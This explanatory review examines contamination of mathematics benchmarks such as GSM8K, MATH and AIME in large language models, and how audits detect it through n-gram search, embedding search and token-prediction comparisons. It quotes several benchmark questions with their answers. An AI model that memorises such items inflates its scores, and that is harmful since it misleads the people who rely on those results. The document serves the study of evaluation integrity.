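# Contamination of mathematics benchmarks in large language models: the evidence and how audits are done

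## What is contamination, and why are mathematics benchmarks exposed to it?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, test their models on benchmarks and publish the percentage of correct answers, which others use to rank the models. The ranking is fair only if the questions are new to the models. But language models learn from huge amounts of text, much of it copied from the web, and the popular benchmarks are on the web too. Contamination is the presence of benchmark questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. A contaminated model may answer partly from memory, so its score may overstate how well it would do on new questions.

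Concern about contamination in mathematics grew as scores far exceeded forecasts. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) introduced a benchmark of competition problems in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, and the best model they tested scored 6.9%. They extrapolated that a model would need about 10^35 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to reach 40%, which they called impractical. Later that year, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* that a model would need 10^16 parameters to reach 80% on GSM8K, a much easier benchmark. By March 2023, OpenAI was reporting that GPT-4 scored 92.0% on GSM8K. Better training methods or leaked questions could produce such a rise, and contamination audits try to distinguish between these causes.

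### The benchmarks

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) still lists GSM8K, MATH and AIME among the tests that developers routinely use to compare their leading models.

| Benchmark | Released | Questions | Level | Form of answer | Weight of one test question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | October 2021 | about 7,500 training, 1,319 test | grade school | a number | 0.08 points |
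| MATH | March 2021 | 7,500 training, 5,000 test | high-school competitions | a number or short expression | 0.02 points |
| MATH-500 | May 2023 | 500 test | as MATH | as MATH | 0.2 points |
| AIME | yearly since 1983 | 30 a year, in two papers of 15 | selective competition | a whole number from 0 to 999 | 3.3 points |

The training split is the part of a benchmark that its makers release for training models, and the test split is the part they reserve for scoring.

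OpenAI paid people to write the GSM8K questions, which take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic to solve. One question in the test split is roughly: Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. How much does she earn a day? The answer is $18.

MATH draws on decades of American contests and covers seven subjects at five levels of difficulty. In one sample question, Tom has one red, one green and one blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and the solver must find how many different pairs he can pick. The answer is seven. Hendrycks and colleagues gave a few university students 20 test questions each. One who disliked mathematics got 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%.

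MATH-500 came out of other research at OpenAI. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues (2023) feared that their models would overfit to MATH's 7,500 training problems, so they moved 4,500 of the 5,000 test questions into their training set and kept the other 500, chosen at random, for scoring. Researchers still use MATH-500, for instance in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). A model trained on the enlarged set can be heavily contaminated on the original test split without being contaminated on MATH-500.

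The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is an exam for strong high-school students. On a leaderboard, "AIME 2024" means that year's 30 questions. In one of them, Aya walks 9 km each morning and stops for a coffee of fixed length. The outing takes 4 hours at her usual speed and 2 hours 24 minutes when she walks 2 km/h faster. The task is to find how many minutes it takes when she walks 0.5 km/h faster than usual, and the answer is 204. With only 30 questions, a single leaked one can change a model's score by more than three percentage points.

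### How a model reads and writes

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and it writes by picking from the likely ones, over and over. Anyone who can see those probabilities can also measure how well the model predicts a text that somebody else wrote. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of t tokens, to which the model gave the probabilities p₁ to pₜ,

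perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₜ) / t ).

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.125 and 0.25 to the three tokens in "earns 18 dollars". The logarithms are −0.69, −2.08 and −1.39, and their average is −1.39. The perplexity is exp(1.39), or 4, the same as if the model had given equal probability to four possible tokens at each step. A model trained on many copies of the duck question might assign 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 instead, for a perplexity of about 1.16. Low perplexity alone is weak evidence of contamination, because formulaic text is also easy to predict.

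Models usually do better at mathematics when they write out a chain of thought, the reasoning steps before the final answer. Cobbe and colleagues found that one model's score on GSM8K fell from 20.6% to 5.2% when they trained it to give the answer directly. The benefit was not yet dependable in 2021, when Hendrycks and colleagues found that writing steps first made their models slightly worse on the harder MATH questions. A leaked solution can matter as well as a leaked answer, because the solution supplies the steps.

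How much an outsider can check depends on what the developer releases. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, such as those in Meta's Llama family, and obtain its token probabilities. Outsiders can only query a closed model through its provider's service. As Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, such services typically hide the probabilities needed to calculate perplexity. Only a few open-weight projects, including Olmo and Pythia, also publish their training text.

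### How test questions get into training data

Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a vast scrape of web pages, books and code. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a much smaller collection, often questions paired with good answers. The survey *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes leaks at both stages, because the scrape is too big to clean completely and fine-tuning data, whether people or other models wrote it, may resemble the test.

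The mildest kind of leak is a question without its answer, such as when a teacher puts the duck problem on an online worksheet and a web crawler collects the page. Leaking the answer too is generally worse, according to *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023), because a model can memorise the pair. GSM8K can leak this way without any mishap, because its questions and solutions are in a public code repository that a crawler can copy.

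Hendrycks and colleagues note that many of the competition problems in MATH are available on the Art of Problem Solving website, where students post and argue over solutions. Students do the same with AIME problems soon after each exam. Lightman and colleagues tried to remove the MATH test questions from their pretraining text by matching strings of characters, but conceded that they could make no strong guarantees, since people also post questions online in their own words.

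String matching easily misses reworded test questions. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had a language model rewrite test questions while keeping the numbers and answers the same. In their version, Janet's ducks "produce" the 16 eggs and she has three for her "morning meal". Training Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model, on such paraphrases raised its score on the original GSM8K test from 28.7% to 95.3%. Translation also evades string matching. In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained a Llama 3 model on a French version of the test questions from MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics benchmark, and its score on the English original rose from 42.0% to 95.1%. Korean, the least effective of the seven languages they tried, still raised it to 81.7%. Both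 teams deliberately trained their models on whole test sets, so the figures show how much a disguised leak can raise a score, but not how often such leaks happen.

Test questions sometimes get into training data by accident. Yang and colleagues found reworded copies of 769 MATH test questions, 15.4% of the test split, in MathInstruct, a public fine-tuning collection that draws partly on MATH.

Contamination is hardest to judge when a model is trained on synthetic questions that resemble those in a benchmark. *TinyGSM* (2023) describes a large set of GSM8K-style questions, all written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Fine-tuning on them raised the score of a small model, Phi-1.5, from 44.6% to 68.2% on the GSM8K test. Phi-1.5 may simply have got better at arithmetic word problems. But if the model that writes the questions was trained on a benchmark, it may reproduce parts of that benchmark, and the developer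 who uses its output cannot easily tell. Yang and colleagues found that a fine-tuning set written by an OpenAI model contained reworded versions of 21 of the 164 questions in HumanEval, a coding benchmark.

### Two definitions

It is debatable whether training on a close variant of a test question counts as contamination. In one GSM8K test question, Emil is 19, and at 24 he will be half his father's age and twice his brother's. The task is to add the father's and brother's present ages, and the answer is 50. A training question has the same structure but different names and numbers, and its answer is 47. Cobbe and colleagues had tried to avoid such pairs. Yang and colleagues thought that training on questions with the numbers changed might teach a model the pattern and little else, but they left open whether this should count as contamination.

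Most researchers define contamination by what is in the training data, but they differ on what counts. Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, count any leak that gives a signal about the right answer to at least one test question. Their definition includes paraphrases but excludes questions that appear without answers, even though they expect such questions to help a model somewhat. Xu and colleagues include questions without answers, and they apply the term "leakage" to a benchmark's training split as well as its test split.

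The rival definition is based on benchmark scores. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) call a model contaminated if it does significantly better on a benchmark than would be predicted from its results on a similar reference benchmark and other models' results on both. Their paper, *ConStat*, presents a statistical test based on this definition. Yao and colleagues likewise look for knowledge of the test that does not generalise. Dekoninck and colleagues argue that training sets are now so large that some overlap is almost certain, so overlap alone is weak evidence of whether a score is trustworthy. They add that a developer can inflate a score without leaking anything, by building many versions of a model and keeping whichever does best on the benchmark.

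A model can be contaminated under one definition and clean under the other. A strong model whose training data includes the duck question, but which would have solved it anyway, is contaminated only under the first definition. A model picked from a hundred candidates for its GSM8K score may be contaminated only under the second. Both definitions are also hard to apply in practice. The first requires training data that developers rarely publish. The second requires a reference benchmark that tests the same skill, and other models to compare with. If those models all have inflated scores too, the inflation is hard to detect.

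In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a model on close equivalents of half the questions in MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles in story form. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, and a search for copies alone would not explain the gain on the half that had none in the training data. Accuracy on a related benchmark stayed flat, but the model started near chance there, so this is weaker evidence that the gain doesn't transfer. Whichever definition of contamination is used, it is a fact about the data and is distinct from score inflation, the part of a score that would vanish on equally hard questions the model had not seen, and either can be large while the other is small.

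### Training on the training split

Models may be trained on a benchmark's training split. GSM8K and MATH include training splits with worked solutions for this purpose, and Palavalli and colleagues say flatly that using them does not contaminate the test.

OpenAI disclosed in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it had added data from the training splits of GSM8K and MATH to GPT-4's training data to improve the model's mathematical reasoning. This data was a tiny fraction of the total, and OpenAI held some of the questions back. It recommended reading GPT-4's 92.0% on GSM8K as "something in-between true few-shot transfer and full benchmark-specific tuning", that is, between the score of a model that has seen only a handful of examples and the score of one trained specifically for this test. OpenAI also searched the pretraining data for 50-character fragments of 1,000 sampled test questions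 and estimated that about 1% had leaked, though such a search can miss reworded copies.

That 92.0% is hard to compare with the score of a model that never saw the training split. Part of the gap may be due to mathematical ability and part to familiarity with the style of question, and the two scores alone are not enough to separate them. In experiments on summarising and question answering with GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, Palavalli and colleagues found that extra pretraining on similar examples often helped as much as extra pretraining on the test itself. Whether that carries over to mathematics and to much larger models is uncertain, but it suggests that permitted training on similar questions need not help less than forbidden training on the test. Xu and colleagues, who audited 31 open models for signs of training on benchmark data, object mainly to developers not disclosing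 it, because readers then can't allow for it as they can with OpenAI's score.

Yang and colleagues found that 79 of MATH's 5,000 test questions have reworded versions in its training split, so even a developer who follows every rule trains on those versions. For example, "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?" is in the test split, and the training split has the same question with "divisible by 11" instead.

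### Why auditors pick mathematics

Xu and colleagues chose to audit GSM8K and MATH because both have official training and test splits to compare and scores on them are widely reported. They also chose them because good training material for this kind of problem was scarce, which made it tempting to train on the benchmarks' own questions. AIME has no official splits, but it has a new exam each year, so an audit can compare a model's scores on older exams with its scores on exams written too late to be in its training data.

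A program can mark short answers such as "18" or "204" without a human judge, so an auditor can easily test dozens of models on thousands of questions. Guessing rarely works when the questions aren't multiple choice. But short answers are also easy to memorise, and crawlers pick up the same public solutions that make contest problems convenient to collect.

An auditor can also change the numbers in a mathematics question and calculate the new answer, which isn't possible with a question about the date of a battle. If Janet's ducks lay 20 eggs instead of 16, she earns $26 instead of $18. The method is the same and the arithmetic is no harder, but a model that had only memorised "18" would get the new question wrong.

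## What can a search of the training data show?

Anyone with access to a model's training text can search it for the test questions. This is the most direct kind of audit, and it can find the leaked page itself, but the result depends heavily on what the auditor counts as a match.

### Matching runs of words

The usual method compares n-grams, runs of n consecutive words or tokens. One GSM8K question concerns Henry, who has 57 toy cars and 73 toy motorcycles to assemble. A car needs four wheels, a motorcycle needs two, and he has a box of 650. The task is to find how many wheels will be left, and the answer is 276. The original wording is 50 words long. (Most auditors count tokens, but words are easier to follow.)

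The auditor first splits the question into every run of eight consecutive words (n = 8). The first run is "Henry needs to assemble some toys, specifically 57", the next starts at "needs", and there are 43 in all. A program then looks up each run in an index of the training text. Many auditors convert everything to lower case and strip the punctuation beforehand, so that a stray comma doesn't hide a match. Next the auditor calculates a score, such as the share of the question's words that lie inside a matching run, and flags the question if it passes a threshold. Finally, someone compares the flagged questions with the passages they matched.

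Suppose a worksheet in the training text has the same first 34 words but ends with a different question. Then 27 of the 43 runs match, or 63%. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024) describes the rules that developers have applied to partial matches. For GPT-3, OpenAI flagged a question if even one run matched. For PaLM, Google required more than 70% of the runs to match. Henry's question would count as contaminated under OpenAI's rule and clean under Google's.

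Neither rule catches a paraphrased question. The leaked copy might read: "Henry is putting together 57 toy cars and 73 toy motorcycles. Every car takes four wheels and every motorcycle two. From a box of 650, how many remain?" The numbers and the answer are the same as in the original, but no run of eight words matches. Stock phrases cause false matches. A page with a question about how many chocolates "will be left if he has a box" of 24 and eats five shares eight words in a row with Henry's question, but it wouldn't help a model answer that question.

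Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) encountered this kind of false alarm when they audited their own data in *SRPO*, a paper on a new training method. They searched OpenThoughts-3, the public collection they used for fine-tuning, for any run of eight tokens from their test questions. They found no matches for the 1,319 GSM8K questions or the 30 from AIME 2024, and three for the 500 in MATH-500. All three were common phrases, such as "find the value of x such that". Without those questions, their model scored 81.0% instead of 81.2%.

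Reading the matches was enough to dismiss them, but the clean result covers only the fine-tuning data. The model began as Qwen3-8B, whose pretraining text is not public. A search for 8-grams would also have missed paraphrased questions in OpenThoughts-3.

### How the choice of measure changes the answer

Singh and colleagues compared overlap measures by checking whether models did better on the questions each one flagged. They had the training text of two model families, Meta's Llama 1 and the open Pythia models, and they tested seven models on 13 benchmarks, including GSM8K and MATH. For each measure they calculated

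estimated gain = score on the whole benchmark − score on the unflagged questions.

They then divided the gain by its standard error, σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores on single questions and N is the number of unflagged questions. Suppose a model gets 50% on all of GSM8K and 45% on the 700 questions that an auditor leaves unflagged. The estimated gain is 5 points and the standard error is 0.5/√700, or 1.9 points. The ratio is about 2.6, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

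Three of the four measures, taken from earlier developers' reports, add up all the matching fragments of a question, even if each comes from a different page. The fourth, which Singh and colleagues devised, counts only the longest single match. The difference matters for word problems, which are full of fragments like "a mosaic with chips of" that match unrelated pages.

On GSM8K and MATH, the three older measures showed no significant gain for any of the seven models. The longest-match measure showed a significant gain for all four Llama 1 models on GSM8K and for three of the four on MATH. An auditor using an older measure would have concluded that contamination had no detectable effect on these scores. The search also missed questions on which the models had an advantage when it used runs of 10, 13 or 20 tokens instead of eight, or when it ignored passages that occurred only once in the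 corpus.

In this study, the longest match for Henry's question in Llama 1's training text was a fragment that mentioned 73 motorcycles, but 84 cars instead of 57. The question scored 0.115. The best threshold for GSM8K was 0.12 for the two smaller Llama models, and 0.10 and 0.11 for the two larger ones, so the question counts as clean for the small models and contaminated for the large ones. Only the large models answered it correctly. Singh and colleagues doubt that this match is a false alarm, though they warn against reading much into single questions. But the fragment has the wrong number of cars and no answer, so it seems unlikely to have helped much.

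There are other reasons to be cautious about the estimated gains. Singh and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the strongest result for each model and benchmark, which makes it easier to find an effect. Their evidence is also correlational, and questions that share long phrases with the web may be more ordinary, and so easier, than the rest. For Pythia, up to about 90% of a benchmark's questions had some match in the training text at the loosest settings, yet there was no significant gain on GSM8K or MATH. Either the matches were meaningless or the models were too weak to benefit from them, and this method can't show which.

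### Searching by meaning

To find paraphrased questions, auditors use an embedding model, which converts a passage into a vector, a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness for two vectors u and v is their cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The two versions of Henry's question should come out close together. So should a renumbered question with 60 cars, or some other puzzle about wheels, so a person or a language model has to read the closest pairs and pick out the real copies.

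Spiesberger and colleagues searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for "soft contamination", their term for training on items that match a test question in content but not in wording. The search covered a random 1% of the pretraining text and all the data from later training stages, about 260 gigabytes in total. Converting this to vectors took eight high-end processors about two days. They compared the data with two coding benchmarks, MBPP and CodeForces, and two sets of reasoning puzzles, MuSR and ZebraLogic. None of these is a mathematics benchmark, so the percentages below do not apply to GSM8K, MATH or AIME.

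For each coding question, they took up to 100 passages per dataset from the most similar 0.1% and had Google's Gemini models judge whether each was a "semantic duplicate", meaning that learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question. Every MBPP question had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 75.9% of CodeForces questions. They found none for MuSR. For ZebraLogic, they found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test in data from the last stage of training, even though Olmo's developers had filtered their data and were reporting a ZebraLogic score. The developers have since corrected the error.

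The definition of a duplicate is broad. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs that were classified, the training item was a different problem with the same algorithm. One MBPP task asks for a function that calculates the volume of a sphere, and its duplicate is a function that does the same in another programming language, which any large collection of code will contain. By the same standard, a question with its numbers changed would count as a duplicate, and a large web corpus would probably contain one for nearly every question in GSM8K. The 100% figure for MBPP is therefore stronger evidence that simple coding tasks are common than that the test leaked.

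The 20-point gain on MuSR mentioned earlier comes from experiments on Olmo 3 that compared exact copies with equivalents. The experiments also covered ZebraLogic and MBPP. The equivalents in the table are new stories with the same logic for MuSR, reworded puzzles for ZebraLogic, and rewritten tasks and solutions for MBPP.

| Benchmark | Accuracy before | After exact copies (trained half / other half) | After equivalents (trained half / other half) |
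|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0% | 87.9% / 87.3% | 85.8% / 86.2% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | 48.4% / 43.4% | 39.2% / 36.2% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | 63.0% / 48.8% | 55.1% / 53.6% |

Training on equivalents produced a large gain on MuSR but not on ZebraLogic, where one combination of changes cut accuracy to 28%. Training on equivalents of MBPP problems also raised the score on HumanEval, a separate coding benchmark, from 55.3% to 67.0%, so the model seems to have learned something that applies beyond MBPP. Training on passages that had similar vectors but were not duplicates gave no clear gain on any benchmark, so similarity of topic alone is unlikely to explain the gains.

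In these experiments, the model trained only on duplicates. To test a more realistic proportion, the team estimated how common duplicates are in Olmo's data. About 40% of the top 0.1% of matches for MBPP were duplicates, or about four in every 10,000 training examples for each question. The team then replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with four equivalents of each of 125 MuSR questions. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 MuSR questions than models trained without the equivalents. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the model trained on clean data got worse.

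Spiesberger and colleagues consider the amount of exposure they used conservative, but it comes from simple coding tasks, and MuSR had no duplicates in the corpus. They added equivalents of all 125 questions at once, so one training example in 20 was an equivalent. For mathematics, experiments that train models on copies of MATH are better evidence of how much exposure raises a score.

The study tested several developers' published filters on the duplicates it had found. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs. All of them together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs. Developers use the same kind of filter to protect mathematics benchmarks. Paraphrased MATH questions have turned up in the public collection MathInstruct, so there is little reason to expect the filters to do much better on mathematics benchmarks.

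### What developers report about their own data

Developers can search text that outsiders never see, and some publish what they find. In 2020, OpenAI published a comparison of GPT-3's scores on whole benchmarks with its scores on the clean part. Singh and colleagues later made the same kind of comparison. They say that developers have often found a lot of overlap but concluded that it had no effect on scores, or even lowered them. Singh and colleagues attribute this largely to poorly chosen measures and thresholds.

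The filters that developers disclose still rely mostly on matching text. Spiesberger and colleagues' survey of model releases lists exact matching for Llama 3 (2024). DeepSeek-R1's developers looked for matching runs of 10 tokens or words, and Qwen2.5-Math's developers looked for runs of 13. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic used runs of 20 and also searched for exact copies. All of these runs are longer than the eight tokens that worked best for Singh and colleagues. Google mentions a search by meaning for Gemini 2.5 but gives no details. Newer releases often refer back to older reports or leave the subject out.

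Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) describe a more thorough check in *IronLLM*, a report on a small model for robots and cars from the Chinese carmaker Xpeng. They searched their pretraining text for matching 5-grams, giving rare wording more weight so that stock phrases counted for little. In the overlap score, the question counted for 75% and the answer for 25%. They also searched part of their fine-tuning data for passages similar in meaning to the benchmark problems, and had a language model and then people check the closest pairs. On GSM8K, the model scored 78.6% on all questions and 76.9% on those they considered clean. They give no such comparison for MATH.

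The gap of 1.7 points is hard to interpret because Yang, Jiao and colleagues don't say how many questions they flagged. If they flagged a tenth of GSM8K, the model must have got about 94% of the flagged questions right, which would suggest memorisation. If they flagged half, it must have got about 80% right, hardly more than on the rest. Differences of this size can also arise when a model gains nothing from leaked questions. On MBPP, the score rose by 2.3 points when they removed the flagged questions, presumably by chance or because the remaining ones were easier.

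Outsiders can rarely check such reports. Singh and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, had access to Llama 1's training text. Spiesberger and colleagues chose Olmo 3 because its developers publish its training text. They warn against concluding that Olmo is unusually contaminated, since outsiders cannot run the same search on its closed competitors. For most models on a leaderboard, an outside auditor has to look for signs of contamination in the model's behaviour, such as the probabilities it assigns to the words of a test question.

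## How did an audit of 31 models use token predictions to find leaked questions?

A model usually predicts text from its training data better than new text of the same kind. An auditor who can download a model can therefore look for leaks without seeing the training data, by comparing how well the model predicts benchmark questions and similar questions it wasn't trained on. A fair comparison is hard to make, since differences in wording alone may make the new questions harder to predict.

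### The Skywork comparison

Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tried this on GSM8K in *Skywork*, their report on a language model from the Chinese company Kunlun. They had GPT-4 write a reference set of questions and solutions in the style of GSM8K, then measured the loss of 14 models on the reference set and on GSM8K's training and test splits. Loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so a lower loss also means the text was easier to predict. A model that has seen none of the three sets should have about the same loss on each.

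Llama 2 13B came close to that, with losses of 1.38 on the training split, 1.36 on the test split and 1.33 on the reference set. Qwen-14B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had losses of 0.42, 1.03 and 1.14. Wei and colleagues suspected that Qwen-14B, Qwen-7B, Baichuan2-13B, ChatGLM3-6B and Aquila2-34B had been trained heavily on GSM8K's training split or similar data.

Skywork-13B, the auditors' own model, had almost equal losses of 0.97, 1.01 and 1.00 on the three sets, although its training data included many exercises closely related to benchmarks such as GSM8K. Training on similar questions seems to lower the loss on all three sets together, so this comparison can miss it. It can still raise scores, and in a separate experiment, training an early version of Skywork-13B on a billion tokens of exercises raised its GSM8K score from 6.9% to 40.7%.

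Aquila2-34B's loss was 0.51 lower on the test split (0.78) than on the reference set (1.29), while no other model's was more than 0.11 lower. Wei and colleagues noted one such anomaly but did not explain it. *AquilaChat2 34B*, the download page for the chat version of the model from BAAI, a research institute in Beijing, gives the reason. BAAI had pretrained the model on all 1,319 GSM8K test questions, which were in a mathematics dataset of more than two million examples that a partner team had recommended. That team had removed duplicates and checked the quality of the data, but had not searched it for GSM8K.

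BAAI withdrew its GSM8K scores, and in *Aquila2 Technical Report*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) advise others to leave them out of comparisons. BAAI also searched its two trillion training tokens for 21 other test sets, but MATH was not among them. Based on BAAI's admission, a contributor called bpHigh added two of the models to a public database of contaminated models (*Add Aquila model series which have gsm8k test set contamination*). Confirmed leaks of a whole test split are rare, and this one gives auditors a case on which to try their methods.

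OpenCompass, an open toolkit for testing language models, has since adopted the Skywork comparison and its reference set. The reference set is now public, so newer models may have trained on it. That would lower their loss on the reference questions and could hide a leak.

### Measuring how well a model predicts a solution

Xu and colleagues extended the idea in April 2024 to 31 open-weight models and to MATH as well as GSM8K. They used two measures of prediction. One is perplexity, calculated only on the worked solution. For a question q whose solution has the tokens a₁ to aₘ,

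perplexity = exp( −(1/m) Σᵢ ln p(aᵢ | q, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁) ).

The audit gives the model the question first but doesn't score the model's predictions of the question's tokens. Developers often fine-tune a model to predict only the solution, so it may never have learned the wording of the question.

The other measure is n-gram accuracy. Xu and colleagues joined each question to its solution and picked five starting points in the combined text. At each one, they gave the model everything up to that point and had it write the next n tokens, always choosing the most likely token. The continuation counts as correct only if all n tokens match the original. For S questions,

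n-gram accuracy = (1/5S) Σᵢ Σⱼ Iᵢⱼ,

where Iᵢⱼ is 1 if the continuation from starting point j in question i is correct, and 0 if not.

One GSM8K question says that Hana sold 4/7 of her stamp collection for $28 and asks what the whole collection would sell for. The solution begins by saying that she sold 4/7 for $28, "so 1/7 of her collection represents" 28/4, or $7. If a starting point falls just after "so", the model has to continue with exactly "1/7 of her collection represents". Many good solutions could be worded differently, so a model that repeatedly reproduces such passages exactly has probably seen them before.

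Long runs are a much stricter test than single tokens. If its errors were independent, a model whose first choice is right 90% of the time would complete about 59% of 5-grams and 35% of 10-grams. A model that is right 70% of the time would complete only 17% and 3%. A model that has not trained on the questions can still complete some n-grams, because arithmetic and stock phrases are predictable. Mistral-7B completed 17% of the 5-grams in GSM8K.

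### Paraphrases as the reference set

Comparing a model's predictions on the training and test splits is not enough to detect leaks, because the model may have seen both. New exam questions are hard to match to the benchmark's difficulty. So Xu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the benchmark questions and their solutions. In one paraphrase, Hana "received $28 by selling 4/7 of her stamp collection". They made three paraphrased sets for each benchmark and averaged the results, which reduces the effect of any one odd rewording.

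Next they calculated how far accuracy fell between the original text and the paraphrases, as a share of the original accuracy:

relative drop = (original accuracy − paraphrase accuracy) / original accuracy × 100%.

For perplexity they reversed the subtraction, because a familiar text has a lower perplexity than its paraphrase. That version can exceed 100%.

In the audit's worked example, Qwen-7B completes 38.47% of the 5-grams in GSM8K's training split but 21.52% of those in the paraphrases. That is a drop of 16.95 points, or 44.06% in relative terms. On the test split, its accuracy falls from 22.30% to 20.40%, a relative drop of only 8.52%.

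The last step is to subtract the test drop from the training drop, which gives 35.54 for Qwen-7B. GPT-3.5's prose may be easier or harder to predict than the original for reasons unrelated to leaks, but that should affect both splits about equally, so the subtraction removes most of the effect. For example, Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model trained largely on text written by other language models, had a lower perplexity on the paraphrased GSM8K solutions than on the originals in both splits.

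A large positive difference suggests that a model trained on the training split, and a clearly negative one suggests that it trained on the test split. A difference near zero could mean that the model saw neither split or that it saw both to a similar extent.

### A trial with a known leak

To check the method, Xu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on 1,000 questions from each benchmark and compared these with 1,000 held-out questions. They trained it for 20 passes over the GSM8K questions and eight over the MATH questions. They did this both on the whole text, as in pretraining, and on the solutions only, as in fine-tuning. The table gives the relative drops for fine-tuning.

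| Benchmark and measure | Before: seen / held back | After: seen / held back | Difference before | Difference after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 5-gram accuracy | 7.6% / 2.7% | 17.9% / 9.1% | 4.9 | 8.8 |
| GSM8K, perplexity | −0.3% / 0.6% | 41.2% / 21.9% | −0.9 | 19.3 |
| MATH, 5-gram accuracy | 7.7% / 7.7% | 18.1% / 8.0% | −0.1 | 10.1 |
| MATH, perplexity | 12.5% / 11.7% | 37.9% / 14.7% | 0.8 | 23.3 |

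The difference rose in every row, and training the model on the whole text also raised it. But 5-gram accuracy on GSM8K gave a difference of 4.9 before any of this training, when it should have been close to zero, so a difference of a few points on that measure means little. Perplexity separated the two conditions much better.

Training on the seen questions also increased the drop on GSM8K questions that the model had not seen, from 0.6% to 21.9% measured by perplexity. The model had presumably learned the style of GSM8K's solutions, which the paraphrases only partly keep. A sizeable drop on the test split can therefore come from training on the training split alone, which makes test leaks harder to identify.

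The trial used one model and trained it in a very concentrated way. Xu and colleagues intended it to estimate an upper bound on the effect, but 13 of the 31 models they audited had a larger difference in 5-gram accuracy on GSM8K than either version of the trial produced. Developers may train on the whole training split, on many variants of it, or for longer. The trial shows that the method responds to a leak, but it can't be used to set a cut-off for deciding which models are contaminated.

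### Half the models showed signs of training on the training split

For the audit, Xu and colleagues used up to 3,000 questions from each split. They concluded that about half of the 31 models had probably been trained on the benchmarks' training data. The perplexity results for GSM8K divide the models quite clearly. The difference between the two drops was between −2.0 and −0.3 for 15 models and between 4.1 and 75.3 for the other 16.

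The seven models with the largest differences in 5-gram accuracy on GSM8K all came from the Chinese families Qwen, InternLM2 and Aquila2. The table gives relative drops in 5-gram accuracy for some of the 31 models.

| Model | GSM8K training | GSM8K test | Difference | MATH training | MATH test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 44.1% | 8.5% | 35.5 | 32.9% | 28.7% | 4.2 |
| Qwen-14B | 50.5% | 15.3% | 35.2 | 34.2% | 31.0% | 3.2 |
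| InternLM2-20B | 50.2% | 21.1% | 29.1 | 32.8% | 12.3% | 20.5 |
| Aquila2-34B | 54.3% | 31.2% | 23.1 | 36.9% | 18.4% | 18.5 |
| Qwen-1.8B | 52.6% | 29.7% | 22.9 | 29.4% | 19.5% | 9.9 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 31.2% | 13.3% | 17.9 | 1.6% | 4.0% | −2.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.0% | 2.2% | 3.8 | 5.5% | 5.4% | 0.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 6.2% | 5.3% | 1.0 | 5.7% | 6.2% | −0.5 |

The InternLM2 models provide the best check on these results. InternLM2-20B went through an extra stage of training on science and mathematics that its sister model, InternLM2-20B-Base, did not. According to Xu and colleagues, the developers' report suggests that this stage included GSM8K's training split. The difference on GSM8K was 29.1 for InternLM2-20B and −2.4 for the Base model. For the 7B pair, it was 30.1 and −3.2.

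The Llama models and Mistral-7B were near zero, although *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) used a different method and found signs of overfitting to GSM8K in Mistral's models. The two token-prediction audits mostly agree on the models they both tested. Both found strong signs of training-split use in Qwen-7B, Qwen-14B, Baichuan2-13B and Aquila2-34B. They disagree on ChatGLM3-6B, where Wei and colleagues found a clear gap between the splits, but Xu and colleagues found a difference of only 1.6 in 5-gram accuracy and 5.4 in perplexity.

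The audit's main result is that many developers probably used the training splits, often without saying so. Training on those splits is allowed, and Xu and colleagues stress that their measure doesn't imply cheating. It also doesn't measure score inflation, because they didn't compare how many questions a model answers correctly with and without the leak.

### Did the test questions leak too?

There is much less evidence of test-split leaks, and the difference between the two drops does not detect them reliably. Aquila2-34B certainly trained on the GSM8K test questions, but its difference of 23.1 would on its own suggest that only the training split had leaked. The model had apparently become even more familiar with the training questions, so the subtraction hid its familiarity with the test questions.

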